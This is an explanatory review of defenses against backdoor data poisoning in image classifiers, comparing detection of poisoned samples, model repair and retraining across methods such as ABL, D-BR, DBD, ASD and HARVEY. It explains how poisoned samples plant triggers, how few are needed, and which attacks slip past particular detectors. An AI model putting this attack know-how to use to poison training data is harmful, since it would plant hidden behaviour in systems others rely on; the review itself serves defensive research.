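# Two-stage backdoor defenses: does detecting poisoned samples and then repairing the model beat either step alone?

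## What do poison detection and model repair each do, and what counts as a win for the chain?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. Attackers often plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means tampering with a small part of the data that somebody else will use to train a model.

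Most defenses use either detection or repair. Detection methods search the training data for poisoned samples, which are examples that have been tampered with. Repair methods change the finished model's weights (the numbers that training sets) until the trigger stops working. A chain first sorts the samples into suspected poisoned and presumed clean, then uses that sorting to repair the model. Whether a chain beats a single step depends a good deal on what that step is and how well it is carried out.

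### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Much later work starts from an example in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Their classifier for US traffic signs recognized unmarked stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%.

The attack is easiest to follow on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks a target label, say "bird", stamps a small black-and-white pattern in a corner of some randomly chosen photographs, and changes their labels to "bird". In a stamped picture of a truck, only the pattern points to "bird". As Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, the pattern is easy to learn, so the model comes to rely on it. The attacker can then stamp the pattern on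 any image and get "bird" back. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) reproduced the attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that about 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough.

This is dirty-label poisoning, and anyone who looks at the data can see the mistake, because a truck is labeled "bird". In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as the case where the attacker controls training examples but not their labels, as when someone submits a malicious file and antivirus software labels it. Stamping the pattern on real birds hardly works, because the model can recognize a bird without the pattern. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned a quarter of a class this way, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. They then distorted the images slightly before stamping them, so that a bird still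 looked like a bird to a person but was hard for a model to classify. With that change, 75 images gave more than 50% success for half the classes.

### The four measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If *f* is the model, *T(x)* is the test image *x* with the trigger added, *y* is the true label and *t* the target label, then

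ASR = Pr[ *f(T(x))* = *t* | *y* ≠ *t* ].

The condition on the right excludes images that already belong to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, print the formula without it. A perfect model with no backdoor would then score an ASR of 10% on ten equally sized classes, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model gets right.

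Recall is the share of all poisoned samples that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged samples that are actually poisoned. Detection papers often report recall as the "true positive rate", alongside a false positive rate, the share of clean samples wrongly flagged. Precision can be poor even when the false positive rate is low, because clean samples usually far outnumber poisoned ones.

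### Detection alone changes no model

*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector as a method that takes in a training set and returns a cleaned set and a suspicious set. It does not return a safe model. Many detectors do train a model on the poisoned data to see how it represents each sample, but that model may well carry the backdoor. To get a usable model, the defender has to discard the flagged samples and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Filtering and retraining is therefore the proper baseline for detection, and comparing a chain with a detector alone does not show whether the chain is better.

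For example, the recent detector in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a classifier on the suspect data and extracts its internal features for every sample. It then approximates each sample's features with a weighted blend of features from trusted images of the same class, and subtracts the blend from the original. The remainder is the part that the trusted images cannot account for. An unusual clean photograph also leaves a remainder, so the detector looks for a shift that many samples in one class share and flags the samples that lie far along it.

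They then retrained on the remaining images. On CIFAR-10 the retrained model had an average ASR of 0.54% and clean accuracy of 94.61%. Removing the same number of images from each class at random left the ASR at 93.56%, so the low ASR came from the detector's choice of images. A model trained after removing exactly the poisoned samples reached 94.87% accuracy, and one trained on the original unpoisoned data reached 94.97%. A repair stage after this detector could therefore gain only about a third of a percentage point of accuracy. Exact removal left an ASR of 1.11%, higher than the detector's 0.54%, which suggests that differences of around one point are mostly ordinary misclassification and should not count as a win for any defense.

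Older detectors did much worse in the same tests, and their averages are misleading because recall varied widely between attacks. CT averaged 80% recall on CIFAR-10, catching between 83% and 100% of the poisoned samples under ten attacks and none under the other two. PSBD caught every poisoned sample in the plain patch attack but only 2.6% in SIG, a clean-label attack that lays a wave pattern over the image. A defender does not know which attack is coming, so a detector with 80% average recall may catch none of the poison in their data.

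### Repair alone works on the model as it stands

In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) use "backdoor repair" for defenses that modify an already trained model, typically with a little trusted data. A defender may repair a model instead of retraining it because they lack the original data or the computing budget, or because the system is in service and hard to replace. Fine-Pruning, one of the earliest repair methods, removes the neurons that clean inputs barely activate, on the theory that they contain the backdoor, and then trains the pruned model a little further. Other methods search for input changes that act like the trigger and train the model to ignore them.

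Repair alone means repairing the model with a small trusted clean set, without searching for poisoned samples. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven repair methods a clean set equal to 5% of the training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), which they say is in line with earlier studies. They assume the clean set is too small to train a new model from scratch, since otherwise there would be little reason to repair the old one.

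The source of the clean images matters a lot. Repairing the model with images it had already seen in training preserved clean accuracy best but sometimes failed to remove the backdoor, for instance when plain further training was used against an attack that blends a faint pattern over the whole picture. Synthetic images and images from other collections reduced accuracy. This matters for chains because a chain that repairs a model with the samples its detector has passed is using images the model has already seen. In their test of such images, Wei and colleagues assumed that clean and poisoned samples had been sorted perfectly, which no detector can guarantee.

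### What the defender must hold

Researchers study two kinds of attacker. Yang and colleagues assume a malicious contributor who can alter some images and labels but does not control the training, which the defender runs with access to all the data. Gu and colleagues assume a malicious trainer. The user outsources the training or downloads a finished model, checks its accuracy on a private test set, and never sees the poisoned samples. A detector then has nothing to search, so repair is the only one of these defenses the user can apply.

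| | Training data | Trained model | Trusted clean samples | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and retrain | Required, poisoned part included | Not required at the start, though many detectors train one | None for some detectors, dozens per class for others | The detector's own work plus a full training run |
| Repair alone | Not required | Required | Usually required | Usually much less than a full training run |
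| Chain | Required, poisoned part included | Required, or trained along the way | Depends on both stages | Detection plus repair |

A chain needs access to the poisoned training data, so almost anyone who can run one could also filter the data and retrain. The exception is a defender who cannot afford another full training run, which could be the normal case for large models. Some chains separate out suspected poisoned samples during training. The best known is ABL. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes it as isolating the 1% of samples with the lowest loss after 20 passes over the data, training further on the rest, and then unlearning the isolated samples.

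Detectors can use as many clean samples as repair methods do. Yang and colleagues allowed 30 trusted images per class, which is 300 images on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so the CIFAR-100 allowance equals 6% of the training set, slightly more than the clean set in the repair experiments above.

### A worked example

If 5,000 of 50,000 training images (10%) are poisoned, a detector that catches 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones will flag 4,750 poisoned images and miss 250. It will also flag 4,500 of the 45,000 clean images. Its recall is 95%, and its precision is 4,750 out of 9,250, or about 51%. A defender who removes every flagged image keeps 40,750 images.

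The 250 missed images threaten security. They make up only 0.6% of what remains, but that is more than three times the 75 images that sufficed for a plain patch attack. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared test bed that runs 12 attacks against 16 defenses, includes a poisoning ratio of 0.5% among its standard settings, and on 50,000 images that is exactly 250. So this detector, with a recall that looks excellent in a table, may leave behind a complete attack. To get below 75 it would need a recall above 98.5%. Had the attacker poisoned only 500 images, 95% would have left 25 and probably been good enough. (The missed images may also be the ones where the trigger is faintest, in which case the count overstates the danger. It is hard to know without retraining.)

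Losing the 4,500 clean images could reduce accuracy, depending on which classes they come from. If they are spread evenly over ten classes, each class loses a tenth of its images, which usually does little harm. But detectors do not spread their errors evenly. Yang and colleagues' detector flags images only in classes it has already marked as suspicious. Its average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.96%, or roughly 950 images, which would be nearly a fifth of the attacked class if they all came from it. Accuracy on the target class was lower after this filtering (92.95%) than after exact removal of the poison (95.26%), but this is weak evidence that losing clean images reduced accuracy, because the model trained on the untouched clean data scored only 92.80% on that class.

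In a chain, the same detection errors affect the repair stage. If that stage unlearns the flagged set, for example, it would unlearn almost as many clean images as poisoned ones.

### What a fair comparison looks like

The test that would settle the matter holds everything fixed except the chaining. The experimenter poisons one dataset with one attack, trains one backdoored model on it, runs one detector and keeps the output. Then come three runs:

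- Detection only: discard the flagged samples and train a new model on the rest.
- Repair only: apply the repair method to the backdoored model, with the trusted clean samples and nothing from the detector.
- Both: apply the same repair method, with the same clean samples and the detector's output.

The chain wins if it beats each step alone, with a lower ASR at the same clean accuracy or higher clean accuracy at an equally low ASR. Matching filter-and-retrain with much less compute is a smaller win. If the detector had trusted images, the repair-only run should get them too. A method that unlearns flagged samples cannot run without them, so it has no true repair-only version. The nearest substitute is to run it on a random selection of samples the same size as the flagged set.

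Most papers instead compare a new method, with its own detector, repair procedure and clean data, with rivals that differ in all of these. A win in such a comparison may come entirely from a better detector, which would have helped filtering and retraining just as much. In tests by Yang and colleagues, average recall on CIFAR-10 ranged from 40% to 99.7%, depending on the detector. A chain that used the best of these detectors would probably beat filtering with the worst, whatever its second stage did. A win can also come from extra clean data rather than from combining detection and repair.

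Comparing figures across papers is even worse. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that datasets, attacks, poisoning rates and tuning differ too much for such comparisons. Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues recommend equal tuning effort for every method, repeated runs, and a test of each defense when no attack is present. The ASR varied widely for more than half of the defenses they ran ten times under identical conditions, so a single run of each arm would not be enough.

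*TARE* (2026) points out that a drop in clean accuracy measured only on the backdoored model combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the defense would have on any model. To separate them, it runs the same defense on a never-poisoned twin trained with the same recipe and seed. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to single classes. Song and colleagues report one case on CIFAR-100 in which a repair method reduced the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, while the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points.

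## How do chained defenses pass from detection to repair?

The detection stage always passes some of the training data to the repair stage. The defender can unlearn a small set of suspected poisoned samples, retune the model on presumed clean samples, or do both. The requirements for the detector differ greatly between these options. Unlearning can work when the detector finds only 10% of the poisoned samples, which would be far too few for filtering and retraining.

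Another group of defenses keeps the suspected samples in the training data but removes their labels. It is debatable whether these defenses repair anything, but papers usually compare them with chained defenses.

The methods below date from 2021 to 2024. Nearly all the figures come from tests on small image classifiers, mostly run by the people who proposed the methods, so they are useful as history but not as a guide to current models.

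### A small set of flagged poison: ABL

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) started by comparing how fast a model learns clean and poisoned images. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks in turn, trained an ordinary model each time, and tracked the loss (the error score that training lowers) separately for the two groups. The loss on the poisoned images always fell much faster, as expected given how easy a trigger is to learn. Under six of the nine attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs (passes over the training data).

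Li and colleagues give two reasons why stopping training early and discarding the samples with the lowest loss fails. First, some poisoned images still have a high loss early on, even though the average is low, and the ones that are missed may be enough for a backdoor, since some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Second, after about epoch 20, many clean images also have a low loss. ABL therefore increases the difference in loss between poisoned and clean images, flags only the samples with the clearest signal, and then removes the backdoor from the model.

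For the first 20 epochs the defender trains on all the data with a modified loss, which the paper calls local gradient ascent (LGA):

L_LGA = E[ sign( ℓ(*f(x)*, *y*) − γ ) · ℓ(*f(x)*, *y*) ]

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss of the model *f* on sample *x* with label *y*, E is the average over the training data, and γ is a threshold, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. While a sample's loss is above 0.5, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training raises it again. The loss on clean samples therefore stays near the threshold, where the model gives the labeled class a probability of about 61%. The loss on poisoned samples falls so fast that it still goes well below the threshold. The formula itself doesn't distinguish clean from poisoned samples, so the support for using it to separate them comes from experiments.

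After epoch 20, the defender isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. Under the plain patch attack, all 500 were poisoned, compared with only 26% when γ was set to zero, which amounts to ordinary training. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the modified loss raised precision from 21% to 100%. The exact formula does not seem essential. The flooding loss, an existing trick against overfitting, also stops the loss from falling too far and worked nearly as well.

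The paper describes the next step inconsistently. In the main text, the defender starts unlearning the isolated samples right after epoch 20. The appendix describes 60 more epochs of ordinary training on the full dataset, to bring clean accuracy back up, with unlearning only in the last 20 epochs. When Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) reran ABL for comparison with their own method in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, they trained for 70 epochs on the data without the isolated samples and then unlearned for five. Leaving those samples out probably matters little for the backdoor, because setting aside 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images still leaves enough for the model to learn it.

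The unlearning loss is

L_GGA = E_clean[ ℓ(*f(x)*, *y*) ] − E_isolated[ ℓ(*f(x)*, *y*) ]

where the first average runs over the presumed clean samples and the second over the isolated ones. GGA stands for global gradient ascent. Minimizing this loss keeps the model accurate on the first set and makes it worse at giving the isolated samples their poisoned label.

ABL works even though the "clean" set still contains nine tenths of the poison. Against the patch attack, it reduced the ASR to 3.04% with 1% of the images (500) isolated. When Li and colleagues instead filtered out those 500 images and retrained, the ASR stayed at 100%. Their explanation is that all the poisoned samples depend on the same link between the trigger and the target label, so breaking it on any 500 of them breaks it for the rest.

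The formula's weighting also helps. Each term is an average over its own set, so one isolated image counts as much as 99 presumed clean images. The 4,500 missed images make up about 9% of the presumed clean set, so together they have roughly one eleventh of the isolated set's total weight.

By the same arithmetic, the method should weaken as the attacker adds more poison. Li and colleagues kept the isolated share at 1% and poisoned half the dataset. The ASR was still only 5% for the patch attack, but between 16% and 27% for three others. With 70% of the data poisoned, two of those three attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. (Nobody should be training on such a dataset anyway, as they point out.)

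If 1% is enough because the poisoned images share a trigger, attacks that vary the trigger from image to image should be harder to unlearn. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks that do this had the highest ASR after ABL, 18% and 30%, compared with an average of 7.7% across ten attacks. On German traffic signs, however, ABL reduced the ASR of one of them, Dynamic, to 6%, while an attack that blends one fixed pattern into every image still had an ASR of 25%. Li and colleagues suspect that blended patterns look too much like natural backgrounds, which makes them harder to isolate and unlearn.

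ABL needs high precision from its detector but very little recall. In the standard test, the detector flags only 500 images when 5,000 are poisoned, so its recall cannot exceed 10%.

Li and colleagues also kept ABL's isolation step but replaced the unlearning with ten other treatments, including adding noise to the isolated images, shuffling their labels, fine-tuning the model on the remaining data, and retraining from scratch. With 1% of the data isolated, all ten left the attack success rate above 99.9%. With 20% isolated, retraining reduced it to 11.21% and relabeling the isolated images with a retrained model reduced it to 21.26%, but fine-tuning all layers left it at 99.12%. ABL's figures are identical in both comparisons, so the second appears to compare ABL at 1% isolation with the other treatments at 20%.

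The unlearning step has no set stopping point, because the loss on the isolated samples can keep rising without limit. In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024) compared the unlearning step of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) with their own variant on the same isolated samples. With ABL's version, clean accuracy fell sharply as the attack success rate came down. Clean accuracy stayed high with their variant, which raises the loss on a sample only while the model still gives it the attacker's label. A dataset without poison is a worse case for ABL, because all the samples it unlearns are clean.

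### A poisoned set and a clean set: D-BR

Another way to protect accuracy is to give the repair stage some clean samples as well. *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2022) proposes two defenses that share one detector. Only D-BR ("distinguishment and backdoor removal") repairs an existing backdoored model.

The detector measures how far a sample's features move when the defender transforms the image:

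Δ(*x*) = ‖ *f*ₑ(*x*) − *f*ₑ(τ(*x*)) ‖²

Here *f*ₑ(*x*) is the image's features, the list of numbers by which the model represents it internally, and τ is a transformation, in the experiments a rotation combined with a shift. Suppose a truck image carries the attacker's patch and the label "bird". A backdoored model represents this image mostly by its patch, so its features are close to those of the other patched images. Rotating and shifting the image disturbs the patch, so the model relies on the truck instead, and the features move far from where they were to near those of other trucks. A clean truck image has features near those of other trucks both before and after the transformation, so they move much less.

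Clean-label poison is harder to catch this way. An image of a bird with a trigger patch still shows a bird when the patch is removed, so its features move only a little. The full procedure therefore adds a few epochs of training to push the classes further apart before the defender takes the measurement.

Two thresholds then divide the dataset. The 20% of samples that move least count as clean and the 5% that move most count as poisoned, which on CIFAR-10 means 10,000 and 2,500 images. D-BR does not use the other 75%. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect detector, because the doubtful cases all fall in this unused group, where misjudging them does no harm. Chen and colleagues report a precision of nearly 100% for both sets in most cases.

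The repair stage alternates between two losses, one epoch each:

L_unlearn = average of log *p(y|x)* over the poisoned set

L_relearn = average of −log *p(y|x)* over the clean set

where *p(y|x)* is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. Minimizing the first makes the attacker's label less likely on poisoned images. That also damages accuracy somewhat, and the following epoch on clean images repairs the damage before it builds up.

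Chen and colleagues tested whether unlearning and relearning are both necessary by keeping the detector's output fixed and running each alone for 20 epochs against four attacks. They give these results only as curves. Unlearning alone reduced the ASR, but accuracy drifted downward, so the defender would have to stop at the right moment. Relearning alone kept accuracy high but hardly reduced the ASR. Alternating between them settled at high accuracy and a low ASR. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.29% to 0.31%, while clean accuracy barely changed (92.46% to 92.42%). On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by about one point.

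Another experiment kept D-BR's repair stage and changed the detector, with the same 20% and 5% cut-offs. Two older scoring methods separated poisoned from clean samples so badly that, under three of the four attacks, the repaired model's attack success rate (ASR) was higher than its accuracy on clean images. ABL's loss worked well except against a blended pattern, where the ASR was 24.72%. With the feature-movement measure, the ASR was below 0.5% under every attack. Much of D-BR's success evidently comes from its detector.

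### Only a presumed clean set: PAD-FT

The failure of relearning alone suggests that passing only clean samples to the repair stage may not be enough. In Wei and colleagues' tests, further training on images the model had already seen also sometimes left the backdoor in place. *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) passes on only presumed clean samples, but it limits the model's internal signals before any retraining.

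PAD-FT starts from a trained, backdoored model and its training data. The defender scores every training sample with a symmetric cross-entropy loss, which averages the usual cross-entropy loss with a version that swaps the prediction and the label. The defender then keeps the lowest-scoring samples from each class, 2,500 in total, which is 250 per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 per class on CIFAR-100.

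ABL treats the samples with the lowest loss as poisoned, and PAD-FT treats them as clean. Both score samples with a model that has learned the poisoned labels more or less normally, so the two rules can hardly both be reliable. The conflict may be partly due to timing. ABL scores samples early in training and artificially slows the learning of clean ones. A fully trained model fits nearly all samples, including the poisoned ones, so a low loss is then probably weak evidence either way.

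Selecting equally from each class limits the damage. If the attacker uses a single target label, poisoned images can make up at most 10% of the selected set on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, because they can fill only the target class's share. Xu and colleagues do not report how many poisoned images they selected. As they increased the size of the set, results improved up to a point and then got worse, which they attribute to more poisoned images being selected.

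The next step is activation clipping. A trigger tends to produce abnormally large values inside the network, so the defender puts a ceiling on each layer's outputs, replacing the output *a* with min(*a*, *z*). To find the ceilings *z*, the defender minimizes

L_AC = average of ( *F*_clipped(*x*) − *F(x)* )² + λ Σ ‖*z*‖

over the selected samples, where *F(x)* is the model's output and the sum runs over the layers. The first term keeps the clipped model close to the original on presumably clean images, and the second pushes the ceilings down. The large values that a trigger needs then no longer get through.

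Finally, the defender retrains only the last layer, which limits the computation needed. Half of the loss is the symmetric cross-entropy on the selected samples. The other half rewards the model for giving the same prediction on an image and on a flipped, brightened or otherwise altered copy.

Xu and colleagues report results before (PAD) and after (PAD-FT) retraining the last layer, for three attacks at two poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, retraining reduced the average ASR from 18.65% to 8.07%, while average accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 84.2%. On CIFAR-100, clipping had already brought the ASR below 0.7% in all six cases, so retraining could reduce it very little, and it lowered average accuracy from 64.6% to 58.1%. That drop is not very surprising with 25 images per class to learn from. Clipping also lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PAD's average was more than seven points below the undefended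 models' 92.3%.

The paper's comparison of PAD with MM-BD isolates the detection stage fairly well. Xu and colleagues took PAD's clipping step from MM-BD, which uses a separate set of trusted clean images, whereas PAD selects its own. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD's average ASR was 18.7%, practically the same as PAD's, and its accuracy was about 0.8 points higher. On CIFAR-100, PAD's accuracy was about three points higher. The images PAD selected were therefore roughly as good for clipping as trusted ones. This is useful for a defender who has no trusted images, but it does not show that detection improves on ordinary repair.

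### Suspects as unlabeled images: DBD, D-ST and ASD

In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned sample might be a mostly unaltered photograph of a truck labeled "bird". The harm comes from the label, so a defender could delete it and keep the image for semi-supervised learning. The model learns from labeled samples in the usual way, and for each unlabeled sample it guesses a label and trains toward that guess. If the guess is right, the model learns to classify the poisoned photograph as a truck. When the detector wrongly suspects a clean image, the defender loses only the label and can still train on the image.

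The oldest of the three methods is DBD. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, describe three stages:

1. The defender removes all labels and trains the main body of the network by self-supervised learning, which teaches it to represent altered copies of one image similarly. Without labels the model cannot connect the trigger with the target class, and the patched truck ends up near other trucks.
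2. The defender freezes this part, trains the final layers on all the labels, and ranks the samples by symmetric cross-entropy loss. The half with the lowest loss counts as credible.
3. The defender keeps the labels of the credible half, deletes the others, and fine-tunes the whole network by semi-supervised learning.

Low loss is a much better sign of clean data here than in PAD-FT. The model represents the patched truck as a truck, so the label "bird" does not fit and the loss is high. Huang and colleagues want as little poison as possible in the credible half and do not try to find all the clean samples.

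Their ablation on CIFAR-10 shows what each stage contributes. These are averages over four attacks:

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| DBD, but with the first stage trained on labels | 89.9% | 99.2% |
| First two stages only | 81.9% | 6.0% |
| First two stages, then final layers tuned on the credible half | 78.4% | 3.8% |
| Full DBD | 91.8% | 0.9% |

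Learning without labels removes most of the backdoor but lowers accuracy by more than 12 points. The last stage recovers about ten of those points. Unlike the version above it in the table, full DBD uses the suspected samples' images and retrains the whole network instead of only the final layers. Because both changes are made at once, the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the recovery.

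Other groups had mixed results with DBD. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, six of seven attacks succeeded against it almost every time. They think the loss failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Gao and colleagues found that it stopped five of six attacks, but the one that gives each image its own trigger had an ASR of 100%. They blame the second stage, which trains the final layers on all the poisoned labels and can plant the backdoor there. Chen, Wu and Zhou got an ASR of only 8.48% with DBD against the same attack at the same 5% poisoning rate, which suggests that implementation details matter a great deal.

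D-ST, the other defense in Chen and colleagues' paper, combines D-BR's detector with DBD's training plan. It sorts the samples before the main training starts, so it does not discard every label at the beginning. While the network learns its features, the 20% of samples whose features changed least under image transformations keep their labels, and the model learns to represent those of the same class similarly. The rest are used without labels. The defender then trains the final layer on the presumed clean samples and unlearns the presumed poisoned ones, giving the unlearning term a weight of only 0.001. Raising that weight reduced accuracy.

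The ablation compares three ways of learning the features, each followed by the same final step. Without labels, accuracy averaged 84.2% over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. With all the labels, it averaged 94.0%, but both clean-label attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time. With labels for only the 10,000 images presumed clean, a fifth of the training set, accuracy averaged 91.7% and the attack success rate averaged 1.2%. Those labels therefore recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost by discarding all labels.

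Chen and colleagues also trained features without labels and then fitted an ordinary classifier on the poisoned labels. Two blended attacks and SIG still succeeded at least 99% of the time. In nearly the same experiment, Huang and colleagues had found that an attack using a blended picture of Hello Kitty succeeded only about 12% of the time, though with half as much poison. Apparently, a model can learn a pattern that covers the whole image as a feature even when it trains without labels.

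ASD, Gao and colleagues' method, sorts the samples again in every epoch while it trains. It starts with ten trusted images per class as the clean pool and treats the entire dataset as suspect and unlabeled. The pool then grows in three phases:

- For 60 epochs, it grows by ten samples per class every five epochs. The defender picks those with the lowest loss in each class, since a small pool with unequal classes would wreck the training.
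- For the next 30 epochs, it contains the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, whatever the class. Filling a quota for the target class at this point would let in more poison.
- For the last 30 epochs, it contains the half of the dataset that the model is slowest to learn.

The last phase deals with clean images that are difficult to learn. Their loss is high, like that of poisoned images, so a rule based on loss keeps excluding them. Gao and colleagues therefore make a temporary copy of the model, train it for one epoch on all the data with the original labels, and measure how much the loss on each sample drops. The loss drops faster on poisoned samples than on difficult clean ones, as reported in the ABL paper. They then move the half whose loss dropped least into the clean pool and discard the copy.

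For the ablation, Gao and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 20% for three of the four attacks. Without the last phase, accuracy was only about 80%, compared with about 93% for the full method in the main tests. Without the first phase, the defense failed, and without the middle one, it ended with lower accuracy and a higher ASR. Most of these results appear in charts, and the 80% accuracy is the only one the text gives as a number. The defense also depends heavily on its small set of trusted images. With ten instead of 100, two of four attacks succeeded 99% of the time. The defense withstood up to three poisoned images among the 100, but with four, two attacks almost always succeeded.

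Chen, Wu and Zhou measured how well these pools separate the data when 5% is poisoned. ASD's suspect half contained 94.7% of the poison on average over seven attacks, and DBD's contained 70.7%. Against the attack with a different trigger for each image, DBD's suspect half contained only 21.5% of the poison, less than a random half of the dataset would. Nearly 2,000 poisoned images therefore kept their labels, which is hard to reconcile with the ASR of 8.48% in the same paper. Both methods also placed almost half of the clean images in the suspect half, so a defender who discarded the suspects would lose half the dataset.

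Strictly speaking, repair starts from a backdoored model. Only ABL clearly fits that definition, because its model learns the backdoor and then unlearns it. D-ST trains a backdoored model only to sort the samples, then trains the final model from scratch, and ASD discards its temporary copy every time. Both are closer to filtering and retraining, except that the filter removes labels instead of images. DBD is the hardest to classify. It is meant to prevent the backdoor from forming, but if Gao and colleagues are right that its second stage can plant one, its third stage has something to repair.

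The difference also affects computing time, because ABL, ASD and DBD are all full training runs. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues timed ABL at 3,200 seconds, ASD at 9,990 and DBD at 45,850. On their 30-class subset of ImageNet, DBD took 223,100 seconds, or about two and a half days, while ABL took a little over an hour.

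## Does the chain beat filtering the data and retraining from scratch?

When the detector is good, detecting poisoned samples and then repairing the model usually doesn't beat filtering the data and retraining from scratch. Two groups have compared retraining with other second stages using the same flagged samples, so their results isolate the effect of the second stage. In the first test, training that also used the flagged images reduced an already negligible ASR slightly further but took about six times as long as retraining. In the second, retraining did better than three of four alternatives. The fourth, which continues training the backdoored model on the data that passed the filter, did about as well with less computing.

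Both groups worked with small image classifiers. Comparisons of whole methods also favor retraining, but they are weak evidence about second stages because the methods differ in their detectors too.

### Detecting poison with a deliberately backdoored model

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Qi Zhao and Christian Wressnegger propose HARVEY, a detector followed by ordinary retraining that needs no trusted images. DBD and ASD sort samples with a model that has learned mostly clean features, and flag the samples that do not fit it. HARVEY does the opposite, using a reference model that has learned the trigger and as little else as possible. Triggers are easy to learn, so a thoroughly backdoored model is easier to obtain than a clean one.

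The defender scores each sample by its reverse cross-entropy loss, which simplifies to

L_RCE = C · ( 1 − *p(y|x)* )

where *p(y|x)* is the probability that the reference model gives to the sample's label and C is a constant. A score near zero means that the model is confident in the label, and a score near C means that it rejects it. DBD uses this loss mixed with ordinary cross-entropy, but Zhao and Wressnegger found that the reverse part does most of the separating. It also has a fixed range, so the defender can set the threshold at C/2 whatever the attack. A sample then counts as poisoned if the reference model gives its label a probability above one half. (The printed threshold, 4.6052, doesn't quite fit the printed settings, under which the cut-off would be 60%.)

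The procedure has four steps:

1. The defender trains an ordinary model on all the data for 20 epochs and takes the half of the dataset with the lowest scores as the first suspect set.
2. The defender trains a new reference model on the suspects for ten epochs, then spends one epoch raising its loss on the presumed clean samples that it classifies correctly. The model rescores the whole dataset, and the lower-scoring half of the flagged samples becomes the next suspect set. This repeats for 20 rounds.
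3. The defender checks the flagged samples again with the reference model from the first round and returns some of them to the clean set.
4. The defender trains the final model from scratch on the clean set for 100 epochs.

The second step is the reverse of ABL's unlearning, because it makes the model forget the clean samples instead of the poisoned ones. Each round leaves a suspect set with a higher share of poisoned samples, so the next reference model is more strongly backdoored and separates poisoned from clean samples more clearly. Without the unlearning, the final model's clean accuracy was 81% to 88%, compared with about 93% for the full method.

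The third step, which Zhao and Wressnegger call meta-splitting, recovers clean samples that were flagged by mistake. If the target label is "airplane", a model trained for 20 rounds to answer "airplane" also gives that label a high probability on clean airplanes, so most of them are flagged too. The less extreme first-round model still gives poisoned images a low score and clean airplanes a high one, so the defender can use it to separate the two.

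On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a common image network, the filter averaged 99.7% recall and 66% precision over six attacks. With 5,000 poisoned images in the data, those averages mean it also discards roughly 2,600 clean ones. Losing them did little harm, since the retrained models averaged 93.5% accuracy, against 93.8% for the undefended ones. That leaves about 0.3 points for any second stage to recover.

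Harder cases left more accuracy to recover. With 20% of the data poisoned, accuracy after retraining was between 89.6% and 92.1%. Zhao and Wressnegger also tried to fool the detector by filling part of the dataset with copies of one clean airplane image, which a model learns as quickly as a trigger. The ASR stayed below 3%, but accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies had replaced real training images.

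### Giving the flagged images a second use

To test whether the flagged images were worth keeping, Zhao and Wressnegger left the detector alone and changed only the final training. Instead of discarding the flagged images, they removed the labels and used the images in semi-supervised learning, as DBD does. They ran this on CIFAR-10 against four attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy, retraining | Accuracy, semi-supervised | ASR, retraining | ASR, semi-supervised |
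|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 93.34% | 92.36% | 0.56% | 0.07% |
| Blend (faint picture over the image) | 93.37% | 94.12% | 0.58% | 0.22% |
| IAB (different trigger for each image) | 93.11% | 92.87% | 0.77% | 0.16% |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 93.56% | 92.44% | 1.22% | 0.48% |

The ASR fell in all four cases, from an average of 0.78% to 0.23%, but retraining had already left hardly any backdoor to remove. A model with 93.3% accuracy gets 6.7% of images wrong. If those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, about 0.7% of images will land in the attacker's class by accident, which is roughly the ASR after retraining. Semi-supervised training may get below that level because it teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

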